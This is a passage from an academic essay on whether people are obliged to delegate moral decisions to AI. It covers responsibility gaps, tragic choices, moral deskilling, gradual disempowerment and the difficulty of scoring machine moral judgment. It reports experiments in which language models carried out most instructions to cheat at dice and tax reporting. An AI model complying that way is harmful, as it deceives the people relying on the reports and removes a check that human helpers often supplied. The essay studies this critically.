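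The company may also deserve blame for things other than delegating, such as buying the worse of two systems, ignoring a complaint from another family, or cutting its night staff until it had no better option than the software. If a law compelled the company to use the software, part of the responsibility moves to the legislators, because having no choice is an excuse. The government then becomes one of the principals and should expect to answer the daughter's questions too.

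It is therefore misleading to describe a responsibility gap as something that complex machines simply produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Deborah Johnson objects to calling computers independent moral agents because this draws attention away from the people who build and use them. Describing gaps this way has the same effect, since people decide whether to use an unpredictable system and whether anyone will have to explain what it does. So a duty to delegate should apply only once particular people have taken on the job of overseeing the machine and answering for it.

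If everyone was careful, this reply leaves the daughter with nobody to blame, but she might have had nobody to blame if a nurse had decided, either. A careful nurse could have talked to the woman for three minutes, followed the company's protocol and reached the wrong conclusion. The nurse could then have told the daughter that she had made the decision and had been wrong. The manager who answers for the software can't say this, because he never considered the mother's case. This is a real loss for someone like Susienka, who thinks a person should bear the weight of such decisions, but it is smaller than the objection first suggested.

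### Whether a gap is worth its price

Another reply is that delegation leaves gaps but can still reduce the number of harms for which nobody deserves blame. In the earlier example, the nurses miss 10 emergencies a year and the software misses 4. Suppose that the nurses were careless in 4 of their 10 cases and blameless in the other 6, and that only 1 of the software's 4 misses was due to someone's carelessness. Delegation then reduces the number of such harms from 6 to 3. Their share of all the harms rises from 60% to 75%, but that makes no resident worse off. On these figures, someone who wants as few of them as possible should prefer the software.

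Even if the nurses were to blame for all 10 of their mistakes and nobody was to blame for the software's 4, choosing the nurses so that families always had somebody to blame would mean six more missed emergencies a year. It is hard to imagine a resident choosing this in advance, without knowing whether she would be one of the six.

Blame also has benefits that don't appear in a single year's figures, because people are more careful when they expect to answer for their mistakes. If nobody at the company expects this, nobody may notice that the software is getting worse. If it misses two more emergencies each year than the year before, it will be as bad as the nurses after three years. The harm from a responsibility gap therefore includes the mistakes people make later because nobody is watching, which is a further reason for Kuflik's background oversight.

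Sparrow would say that some responsibility gaps are unacceptable whatever the benefit. If an army may kill people only when somebody takes responsibility for their deaths, killing fewer people doesn't make up for breaking this condition. This is plausible for war because soldiers kill deliberately, and treating an enemy as a human being may require that a person make the decision to kill them and take responsibility for it. The care company doesn't intend anyone to have a stroke, just as the operator of a driverless taxi doesn't intend it to hit a cyclist. One can therefore agree with Sparrow about weapons and still think that gaps in care and driving are worth accepting if they save enough people from harm. Even in war, a civilian who would survive an attack by the robot but not one by soldiers has a good reason to disagree with Sparrow.

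### Tragic choices

Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His argument concerns what he calls *tragic choices*, in which two moral claims conflict, neither cancels the other, and whatever a person does leaves something to regret. Medical triage is a standard case. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it may give it to the one who will probably gain more years of life, but the other patient's claim on her doesn't disappear.

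Here Danaher follows the philosopher Bernard Williams, who compared moral conflicts to conflicts of desire. If you believe your wedding was on a Friday and then learn it was on a Saturday, you no longer hold the old belief. But if you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and you choose Aruba, you may still wish you had seen New York. Danaher thinks moral claims persist in the same way, partly because values such as freedom and security have no common scale and partly because one person can't replace another.

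He describes three ways in which people cope with such choices. In *illusionism*, they persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic. The doctor might decide that a formula gave the right answer and that the second patient had no real claim. This spares her distress and lets her keep working, but it depends on avoiding the truth and may fail her when she meets the patient's family. In *delegation*, she gets somebody else to choose, or tosses a coin. The other person may bear the burden better, but may also suffer from it, as Facebook's content moderators do when they look at horrifying images so that others don't have to. People who delegate too often may also lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves. In *responsibilisation*, she makes the choice and accepts responsibility for it. This develops her moral character, but others may punish her for a decision that had no right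 answer.

Danaher argues that machines change the balance because they can make a tragic choice without suffering. But people get this benefit only if they accept that nobody is responsible for the result. If the hospital holds the doctor who switched on the system responsible for every allocation, she bears the burden again. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices, to systems that people have reason to think reliable, and to machines that actually weigh the competing claims.

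His argument applies to fewer decisions than one might expect. The software's failure to recognise a stroke was a mistake, not a tragic choice, and nobody should welcome a responsibility gap that hides mistakes. The case would be closer to tragic if the woman were lucid, plainly ill and still refusing help. Most of the 150 alerts each night are difficult because the facts are unclear. That gives the company a reason to find out more, but it doesn't justify freeing anyone from responsibility.

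Danaher considers an objection from Ezio Di Nucci, who denies that people lose any responsibility by delegating. In Danaher's version of Di Nucci's example, a hospital's managers let a machine divide the budget between treatments, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had divided it themselves, so the objection is that choosing a machine should not excuse them. Danaher answers that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the choice that follows is not, as when two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field. He adds that nobody should blame the managers for a tragic choice in the first place. The second point is stronger. The farmers may have no further responsibility for where the boundary runs, but the arbitrator does, and they can ask her for her reasons. Nobody takes over that responsibility when a machine replaces her.

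A related worry is *agency laundering*, in which people hide their own part in a harm by passing the decision through something else. Alan Rubel and colleagues, whom Danaher discusses, accuse Facebook of this. When it emerged that advertisers could use its algorithm to target anti-Semitic users, the company promised to change but pointed to the system's complexity. Danaher wants institutions to discuss openly, before they delegate, whether a choice is really tragic and whether delegation is worth what people lose by it. He also suggests that a social insurance fund could pay the victims if the machine causes serious unexpected harm. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that somebody must answer for calling the choice tragic and for approving the machine, so the responsibility gap he welcomes is narrower than it first appears.

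Danaher is less convincing on transparency. Programmers who automate a decision often have to state exactly how much weight each consideration gets, which can make a tragic choice harder to ignore. This happened in American courts with a program that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Researchers found that it couldn't satisfy several reasonable measures of fairness at once, a conflict that judges had previously settled in their heads without anyone noticing. Danaher replies that designers can build systems that don't reveal how they balance such considerations, and that this is sometimes better. But if nobody can see how a machine weighs the patients' claims, it is hard to know whether it weighs them at all, as his own conditions require. Preferring not to know also seems to be a return to illusionism.

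The relief goes mainly to the doctor, while the patient who doesn't get the ventilator may want an explanation more than anyone. A hospital has some reason to protect its staff from distress and unfair blame. This could strengthen a case for delegation that already rests on better decisions, but it is unlikely to create an obligation by itself. Where two patients' claims are equal, a lottery would give the doctor the same relief much more simply. Danaher accepts this and thinks machines are more useful where many considerations must be weighed.

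### What people do when they can delegate

Danaher wants to free people from blame they don't deserve. Several experiments have examined whether people also use machines to escape responsibility they should accept. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The true total was worth 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had to let a machine do it, which took instructions in one of three ways.

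| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study with 801 people gave very similar results, although its participants could choose whether to delegate and only about half did. The dial probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers counted anyone who moved it even one notch from accuracy as partly dishonest. But half of those who chose example data picked dishonest examples, which was a clearer choice. People seem to find it easier to cheat when they don't have to say exactly what they want.

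This is a warning for any institution that wants to require delegation. Köbis and colleagues recommend that people always have the option not to delegate, and a duty to delegate would remove it. If half of a group used the dial and the rest stayed as honest as those who reported for themselves, 55% of the group would be honest. If everyone had to use the dial, only 15% would be. A care company that tells its software to "reduce unnecessary calls" is using something like the dial, whereas a manager writing a rule about slurred speech would have to state what she is prepared to ignore.

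The researchers also compared machines with human helpers. They had 390 people write instructions for both, and paid 975 others to carry them out. In the die task, participants didn't ask machines to cheat more often than they asked humans, but the machines complied much more often. Across this task and a later one about tax, human helpers followed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Language models followed about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. All four models are now old, and explicitly banning misreporting greatly reduced their cheating. Still, delegation can remove a safeguard that is separate from blame after the event, because software may carry out an instruction that a person might refuse, such as a manager telling a nurse to stop ringing families.

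Observers may be more lenient too. After Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system for a rise in fares in 2017, the head of Germany's competition authority said that companies can't hide behind algorithms. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether delegating to an algorithm protects people from blame. Each of 149 participants solved puzzles, then chose whether a stranger's payment would depend on their own answers or a substitute's. The substitute was another participant for some and an equally accurate algorithm for others. The strangers could then reward or punish the participants. When the result was bad, people who had relied on the algorithm got about 44 cents more than those who had relied on themselves. With a human substitute, the difference was only about 10 cents and could easily be due to chance. This is only weak evidence that machines protect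 people from blame better than humans do, because the sample was small and the two differences were tested separately. Participants were also not significantly more likely to delegate to the algorithm (56%) than to a human (46%).

A much larger study did find a preference for machines. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave 5,639 people a choice between two real charitable donations, one buying a mosquito net for one child and the other buying vitamin A for seven. Depending on their group, participants could instead leave the choice to an AI or to another participant. Among 800 people at a German laboratory, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 7% to a human. In larger German and American samples, 28% delegated to the AI and 18% to a human. The participants had nothing to gain financially, and nobody had told them how good the AI was. The AI was a network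 trained on other participants' choices.

People who delegated to the AI may have believed it would choose better. In the first sample, 44% of them gave this as their reason, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. But they may have believed it partly because it was convenient. People who could delegate to the AI rated its moral abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical, while people who could delegate only to a human rated them at 2.47 in both cases. The effect is small, and even the highest rating is below the middle of the scale. Hüholt and Szech also found that people who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI. This could be partly because people who already felt less responsible were more willing to delegate.

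This matters for the second premise of the argument for a duty to delegate, that the machine decides better. If people think more highly of a machine when it can relieve them of a difficult choice, managers who want to be rid of night-time alerts shouldn't decide whether the software is good enough.

Money can also make delegation attractive. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. They could let ChatGPT carry out the transfer by sending the stranger a payment code, although this took much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave significantly less than the others. The more generous types used ChatGPT more often, so the difference wasn't due to selfish people being more likely to choose it. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that delegating eased participants' consciences. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing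 Decisions in Humans* (2024) found that people in another set of economic games usually delegated slightly more often if others couldn't tell. In a trust game, for instance, the share rose from 51% to 55%.

Delegation can make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an experiment in which group members had to contribute enough money together to avoid a shared loss, and delegation made them more cooperative. A review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), explains such results as a form of commitment. Someone who chooses an agent's strategy in advance can't abandon it in anger when another player gives too little. A company could use delegation to hold itself to a fair rule when its staff are tired or annoyed, provided it has stated the rule.

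All these studies measure what people do, feel or think of one another, which doesn't determine who is responsible. For example, in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but a support system let participants choose from all six, four, two or only one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose. People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. But even the people with six options felt responsible for a crash they couldn't have prevented.

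Participants with one option didn't hold the drone's developer more responsible to make up for this. They also made better decisions in the earlier emergencies, whereas limiting people to two or four options brought no clear improvement. The participants were beginners in a simulation with no real consequences, and an experienced supervisor might react differently. But the result suggests what could happen if a law required the care company to follow its software and keep a human in charge. The company could give the nurse a screen with a single button marked "confirm". Residents might be safer, and the company could tell the daughter that the nurse had made the decision.

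## What delegation does to human autonomy and moral skill

A nurse whose screen offers only a button marked "confirm" makes no decisions, and many people would think this bad for her even if the residents were safer. Critics often say that such arrangements threaten human autonomy, but they may mean any of four things:

- The software rings the daughter although the mother has asked it not to, so it overrides a choice about her own life.
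- The nurse no longer decides what to do about a confused woman behind a bathroom door, so she loses a chance to act as a moral agent.
- After three years of this she can no longer judge when a refusal deserves respect and when it is a symptom.
- One supplier's settings come to determine how care companies across the country treat a refusal, and nobody has voted on them.

The first objection is about the resident, the second about the nurse, the third mostly about people who will depend on the nurse later, and the fourth about the public, so answering one may not answer the others. The first also applies to human decisions, since a worried nurse can ignore the resident's wishes. Software that reliably followed the resident's instructions would respect her wishes better than that nurse would.

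### The God Machine

*Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) describes the best-known thought experiment about machines that override people. In it, a computer predicts everyone's decisions and intervenes only when somebody is about to do something atrocious. If a man resolved to kill his brother, the machine would change his mind. He could still lie to his brother, because the machine ignores minor wrongs.

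Savulescu and Persson point out that the law already forbids serious crime, so the machine only makes impossible what people were never free to do. If this is a loss, they think the absence of victims outweighs it. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review that quotes this passage, attributes a similar view to the philosopher David DeGrazia, who warns against exaggerating the value of freedom because moral behaviour is important regardless of how free it is. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), a later reply to critics, Persson and Savulescu add that the machine would leave people with extensive freedom.

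The comparison with law is imperfect, because a law threatens people with punishment but leaves them able to break it, and sometimes they should. People who hid runaway slaves were committing a serious crime under the law, and a God Machine built by that state would have changed their minds. Savulescu and Persson can reply that their machine stops only acts that really are atrocious, but any actual machine would have to rely on somebody's judgment about which acts those are.

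Robert Sparrow objects that people could be unfree under the God Machine even if it never interfered with them. In *Better living through chemistry*, he draws on Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as *non-domination*, on which a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Whoever controlled the God Machine would have similar power over everyone else. Sparrow grants that moral enhancement might in theory be justified even if it threatened freedom, but he thinks people are much more likely to use such technology for ill.

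The old woman may be in a similar position on a smaller scale. Suppose the software has respected her refusal every night for a year, but the company can lower the threshold for ringing her daughter without telling her. On Pettit's account, she is already less free than she thinks. The company can largely fix this by letting her choose the setting and requiring her consent to any change. Sparrow's objection therefore counts against delegating to a machine that somebody else controls at will, as is the case with a lot of software, but it doesn't rule out all delegation.

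### The freedom to fall

John Harris, a bioethicist at Manchester, is the main critic of the God Machine. He defends what he calls the freedom to fall, after Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings able to stand but "free to fall". In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), Harris argues that the only reliable ways to make people morally better are old ones such as education and upbringing, or methods that improve their thinking in general. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), he argues that nothing could count as a moral enhancement if it took away people's chance to choose for themselves to try to be good.

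According to *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Harris claims that both autonomy and virtue require this freedom, but he often seems inconsistent about why he values it. The article also distinguishes freedom of choice from freedom of action. If a machine jams a murderer's gun, he has still chosen to kill and is no better a man. If the machine changes his mind, it takes away the choice itself, and Harris's objection to it is much stronger. Nearly all real devices that stop people from doing wrong block the action and leave the choice intact, such as a lock that prevents a car from starting when it detects alcohol on the driver's breath.

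A related difficulty, raised in *objections to the god machine thought experiment*, is that nobody in a world with such a machine could properly praise themselves or others for refraining from a terrible act, because the machine might have been responsible. This problem is less serious if the machine rarely intervenes. If 1,000 people are tempted to commit a serious crime and then drop the idea, and the machine changed the minds of only 10, each of them can be 99% confident that the decision was their own. That seems enough for some self-respect, though perhaps not for high praise.

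Harris's argument also applies to only some delegation. The freedom to fall is the freedom to do what one knows, or ought to know, is wrong. A nurse who misses a stroke because she is tired isn't using that freedom, and she would be glad to have the mistake prevented. A machine that prevents honest mistakes takes nothing from her that Harris has shown to be valuable, unless it also takes away her chances to choose well.

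### A world with less evil

In *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, Berber (2023) considers a world in which machines make fewer morally wrong decisions than people do, and people follow those decisions without question. There would be less harm, but people would no longer act as moral agents in the matters they had handed over. Berber compares this with the theological problem of why an all-powerful and perfectly good God allows evil. One answer, which Alvin Plantinga defended, is that free will is worth the evil people do with it. Humanity may now face the same choice as God, between a world with less evil and one in which humans decide.

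Berber limits the dilemma to high-stakes decisions, where both the harm prevented and the agency lost are greatest. Berber acknowledges that the comparison between people who stop deciding and creatures made without free will is inexact, because the people could start deciding again but the creatures could not acquire free will.

A familiar complaint about Plantinga's answer is that the murderer enjoys free will while somebody else dies. The same complaint applies to a nurse who keeps the decision for the sake of her own moral life. In the earlier example, six more residents a year would be harmed so that the nurses could keep deciding, and none of them has agreed to it. So one person's interest in deciding can outweigh only small harms to others, or harms that they have accepted. That interest is a much better reason for letting people run their own lives.

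The dilemma becomes harder when it concerns people in general. A *moral patient*, such as a newborn baby, is a being that others can wrong even if it cannot act morally itself. In a 2019 article, John Danaher, who later defended using machines for tragic choices, warned that intelligent machines could reduce people to something close to moral patients. According to Berber, Danaher gives two reasons. Machines may take over most paid work, where many adults develop and use their virtues. And where people still formally decide, they may only approve what a machine recommends, which Danaher compares to "rubber-stamping". Berber adds that many people would welcome the change, because hard moral decisions are stressful and bring guilt when they go wrong.

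Delegation can also give people more chances to act morally. If the software handled the night's alerts, a nurse could spend part of her shift sitting with a man whose wife died last week, which demands at least as much of her character as handling the alerts would. If the company dismisses her instead, Danaher's first worry is justified, though a staffing decision is partly the cause.

Berber proposes to settle the dilemma separately for each field, or even each application. People might accept automated decisions that would save hundreds of lives and refuse those where the only gain was financial. Courts are a precedent, since people already give up the right to settle serious disputes themselves and consider this a mark of civilisation. But courts consist of people, so the disputes are still decided by other moral agents.

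People who decide field by field whether to delegate can also easily lose track of how much they have delegated in total. Suppose a person's moral life contains twenty kinds of serious decision. Handing over one leaves her with nineteen, so the loss seems small. If she reasons the same way each time, she will eventually have none. The last few kinds are surely worth more to her than the first few were, so her reason to keep the rest grows stronger with each one she hands over. Whether people are obligated to delegate one class of decisions may therefore depend on how many others they have already delegated.

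### Does it help that people choose to delegate?

An obvious reply is that a person who freely chooses to delegate is exercising her autonomy. Someone who asks an accountant to do her taxes is no less free, and a patient who tells her surgeon to do whatever seems best during an operation has made a serious decision. The old woman could similarly let the software decide on bad nights. If she understands what she has agreed to and can withdraw her consent the next morning, delegating is one way of running her own life.

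According to Berber, Danaher worries that people will give up their role in making moral decisions voluntarily but without noticing. They will accept one convenient recommendation after another, and no single acceptance will amount to a choice to become a moral patient. The reply therefore covers deliberate delegation much better than habitual delegation.

A person who is morally obliged to delegate a decision can still choose freely to do so, because moral obligation is not compulsion. Someone who keeps a difficult promise is obliged to keep it, but still does so freely. For Kant, autonomy consists in acting on a duty that one recognises. A nurse who examines the software's record, concludes that she owes it to the residents to let it decide, and switches it on has made a moral decision of her own. She has also used Harris's freedom to fall, since she could have done wrong and didn't.

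If the law or her employer forces her to delegate, she has made no such decision, and the company can't defend the policy by pointing to her consent. It has to rely on the harm prevented, as it does when it forbids staff to drink on duty. That can be an adequate defence, but it is the one Savulescu and Persson give of the God Machine. They accept that people lose some freedom and argue the loss is worth it.

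The reply has a further limit even when nobody is forced. The nurse decides once, but the software may then decide 150 cases a night for years. One exercise of agency doesn't obviously make up for thousands of missed ones. Her original choice continues to count only if she can reconsider it. To do that, she must be able to judge whether the software is still deciding well and, if it isn't, do the work herself. Both abilities can fade. Raz's independence condition also allows that people have reason to decide some matters for themselves even if they decide them worse, and in those matters there is no duty to delegate.

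### Moral skills and how people lose them

In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor gave the standard account of *moral deskilling*. Sociologists had used "deskilling" to describe how craftsmen such as machinists lost their skills when automated tools took over the difficult parts of their work. Vallor argued that people could lose moral skills in a similar way. In the Aristotelian tradition, nobody becomes wise by learning rules alone. People need to practise in real situations and see how things turn out in order to learn to notice that someone is humiliated or afraid, judge what is called for, and do it at the right moment. A technology that removes this practice can therefore prevent moral skill from forming or let it decline.

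Vallor discussed automated weapons, digital media that divide people's attention, and robots that care for the sick and old. Caring for a difficult parent is exhausting, but it is also one way adults learn patience, and a robot that did all of it would take away that chance to learn along with the exhaustion. She didn't think this loss was inevitable. Well-designed technology could improve moral skills, for instance by giving people time and support to practise them.

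Losing a moral skill seems worse than losing a craft such as working a hand lathe, because a society can't easily manage without people who can tell when an order is cruel. But moral skills are also less tied to one job. A nurse who no longer weighs residents' refusals at work may still use moral judgment with a teenage son, an ageing father or a neighbour who drinks. Delegating a single class of decisions probably won't make her callous, though it may weaken skills she used only in that job, such as telling over a bad speaker whether a resident means what she says.

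In *The perfect technological storm*, Marten Kaas (2024) describes a related danger, *moral complacency*, in which people give up responsibility for what they decide or do with a machine's help. He traces it to three problems that occur together: people can't see how the machine works, they trust it too much, and nobody knows who is responsible for its output. A complacent nurse may still have all her skills but not use them. Complacency would be easier to reverse than deskilling, but the two are hard to distinguish in practice.

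### What happened to the endoscopists

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

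Before the doctors began using the system, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points) and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when working without the system.

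The study was observational, and its authors list many reasons for caution:

- Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres then took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed nearly twice as many of these examinations in the second period as in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed.
- Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period comes to an end.
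- The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.
- The average number of advanced adenomas per examination, which are the more dangerous kind, didn't change.

Two later publications make the result look less alarming. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a similar AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

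| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before | With the system | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the system was removed than before it was introduced. Six doctors had lower rates than at the start, five had higher rates and two were unchanged. The less experienced doctors might have improved with time anyway, and some of them did few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the figures are compatible with a fall of roughly 5 points, so the trial can't exclude an effect nearly as large as the Polish one.

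The two studies also tested different conditions. The Polish doctors worked with the system on some days and without it on others, while the Norwegians had lost it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary and disappear after people stop using the machine. If so, the Polish doctors still knew how to find adenomas but had come to rely on the system and looked less carefully on days without it, which is closer to complacency than to deskilling. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews the wider evidence on doctors and AI and classes the Polish finding as a signal from a single study that is open to confounding. He concludes that such studies don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

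People who start out with a machine may never acquire the skill. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The article also describes accountants who had forgotten how to do several routine tasks by the time they lost an automated system they had relied on for more than ten years.

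None of these studies measured moral skill, which would be difficult to measure because no test can confirm that a nurse was right to respect a refusal in the way a laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma. A decline in moral judgement could therefore go unnoticed for much longer. The evidence makes it reasonable to expect some decline when people stop making a kind of decision, but it does not show how fast the decline would happen or whether it would spread to the rest of their lives.

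### How deskilling strengthens the duty

If delegation makes people worse at deciding, the machine's advantage over them grows even if the machine doesn't improve.

The Polish figures illustrate this. Before the system was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the same doctors found them in 25.3% of patients when they used the system and in 22.4% when they didn't. A hospital that compared only the last two figures would conclude that the system helped, even though detection with it was no higher than before. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment, so the figures don't show that the system made detection worse. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that many randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of such systems because the doctors in the unaided group had also been using them.

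Suppose that after several years without practice, the care company's nurses would miss 15 emergencies a year instead of 10, while the software still misses 4. The software's advantage has grown from 6 emergencies a year to 11. Now suppose that the software deteriorates until it misses 12. The residents are then worse off than before the company delegated, even though it has used the safest option available each year. Due care still seems to require the company to keep using the software, because the nurses would now miss 15.

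The company could get out of this position by retraining its staff. If the nurses missed 15 emergencies in their first year back, 12 in the second and 10 in each later year, the residents as a group would be better off by the end of the fourth year. But the first year's residents would suffer 3 extra missed emergencies for the benefit of later residents, and a manager who considered only the next year would never start the retraining.

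It is better to keep the nurses in practice from the start. If they handled a fifth of the alerts and so kept their skill, the company could expect 5.2 missed emergencies a year instead of 4. That increase is hard to justify as a safeguard unless the software is likely to fail. The nurses could instead practise on recorded alerts, much as airline pilots practise emergencies in a simulator. This would take some of their time away from residents but put no resident at risk. It would probably preserve their ability to recognise slurred speech better than their moral judgement, because a nurse knows that nobody will suffer if she gets a recorded alert wrong.

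Deskilling also weakens the duty to delegate in one respect. A company may delegate only if somebody can check that the software is still fit to make the decisions. A record of missed strokes may be enough to reveal a medical fault. But to notice that the software has begun to give too little weight to what residents want, a person has to know how much weight is right, and she learns that mainly by making such decisions. If nobody at the company has made one for ten years, its case for delegating may look stronger than ever even though its staff can no longer tell whether it is sound.

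### Government by machine

A society can lose the ability to decide for itself even if its members still make many personal decisions. In 2016 Danaher called this the threat of *algocracy*, or rule by algorithm. His argument assumes that a public decision is legitimate only if the people subject to it can take part in making it and understand it well enough to object. Some algorithms are too complex for people to understand to that degree, even if nobody hides anything. Yet they may produce better decisions than an open procedure would, so a government may have to choose between good results and legitimacy. Danaher considered both resisting such systems and accommodating them, and doubted that either would fully work.

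The strongest reply is that democracies already delegate decisions most citizens can't follow. Few voters understand how a central bank sets interest rates, but parliament gives the bank its goal, appoints its head and can change the law. On this view, self-government requires control over the aims and the power to take authority back, but not an understanding of each decision. Delegating to an algorithm could meet this standard as well as delegating to a bank does. However, authority may be harder to take back from an algorithm. A country can replace a bad central banker with another economist, but it may have nobody left who can take over from a bad algorithm. This problem is much larger for those who defend handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems.

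*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose even this control without any machine seizing power. Governments and economies serve people tolerably well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also, less visibly, because these institutions can't function without them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate. The paper compares a state that no longer needed its citizens to countries that live off oil, whose rulers depend less on taxes and are often less responsive to the public. If machines did most of the work, people might keep the vote but lose the ability to put pressure on governments by refusing to cooperate.

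Refusal is especially important in the police and the army, because a government that wants to fire on a crowd must find people willing to do it. In the dice experiments, human helpers often refused instructions to cheat, while machines mostly obeyed. Replacing officials with software could remove many small refusals like these, and comparing error rates would not measure that loss.

This is a serious problem for a duty built on due care, which considers one class of decisions at a time. A ministry, a tax office and a court may each be right that software makes fewer mistakes in their own decisions. But Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift away from what people want even if every system does exactly what its users asked. Competition makes the drift harder to stop, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues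 quote MacInnes and colleagues on this point: under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". An institution that delegates under this pressure may well describe it as a moral duty.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks scenarios in which people steadily lose power to AI leave out politics. They include only feedback that makes matters worse, he objects, as though people would watch this happen and do nothing. People have argued about new technologies, organised against them and changed their course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. He expects conflict over AI, possibly before the most powerful systems arrive, and therefore sees many possible futures besides steady decline.

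Jedlička is right that disempowerment isn't inevitable, and Kulveit and colleagues also think people can still intervene. But his reply is stronger now than it would be later. A strike succeeds because the employer needs the strikers, and protesters have more influence over a government that depends on their taxes. If delegation gradually removes that dependence, people will have to resist while employers and governments still need their work and taxes. Jedlička himself lists lock-in, in which early choices become hard to reverse, among the forces that will shape the outcome.

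The German Ethics Council, which advises the country's parliament and government, took a more moderate position in its 2023 opinion on humans and machines. It holds that machines must not replace human beings, because they lack practical reason and can't bear responsibility. It still allows some delegation, and judges it by whether handing over a task expands or diminishes human *authorship*, meaning people's capacity to act for reasons and shape their own lives. The Council recognises that the same system can expand authorship for some people and diminish it for others. Software that decides benefit claims in a day may give a mother more control over her life while leaving the official who used to decide them with only clerical work.

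By this test, the duty to delegate is strongest where a machine frees people who had little control before, and weakest where it mainly frees an institution from having to deal with them. The test doesn't settle cases where one group gains and another loses, which are the cases people disagree about most. But it covers the claimant as well as the official. Many arguments about human control leave the claimant out, even though the mother never had much say under the old arrangement either.

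The public can set priorities for a whole country even if machines decide individual cases. If one supplier's software monitors two million old people, its engineers have to decide how many unwanted phone calls are worth one emergency caught in time. Setting that number at 42 is as much a political decision as setting the legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood. Parliament could set it after a public debate that included old people, and let residents choose a different number for themselves. The supplier would then have less discretion than the night nurses had, because the nurses never had to tell anyone what number they used.

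## How reliable machine moral judgement is

Suppose parliament has set the number at 42 and the supplier has built it into the software. Somebody still has to check whether the software applies it well. The company can count missed strokes, because they show up in hospital records the next morning. Wrongful phone calls are much harder to count. The mother says she was perfectly lucid and the call humiliated her, the daughter is glad that somebody rang, and two conscientious nurses who listen to the recording disagree about whether the refusal was clear enough to respect. A duty to delegate requires the machine to decide better than the nurses, but in cases like this people can't agree on how to judge the decisions of either.

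### Marking without an answer key

Conitzer points out that ethics has no precise framework that most people accept, unlike logic, probability theory and game theory. Simple ethical frameworks easily go wrong. For example, a program that only maximised total welfare might recommend killing a patient with a minor illness to give his organs to several others.

Taking a vote doesn't solve the problem. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models' moral competence. They argue that reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, and that adding up their judgements can produce contradictory answers. For example, three nurses might consider the woman behind the bathroom door as follows.

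| | Is she competent to refuse? | Must the company respect a competent refusal, even in danger? | Should it respect hers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Third nurse | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each nurse's answers are consistent, but the majority holds that the woman is competent, that the company must respect a competent refusal, and that it should not respect hers. If testers scored a machine against the majority's answers, it would have to contradict itself to get full marks.

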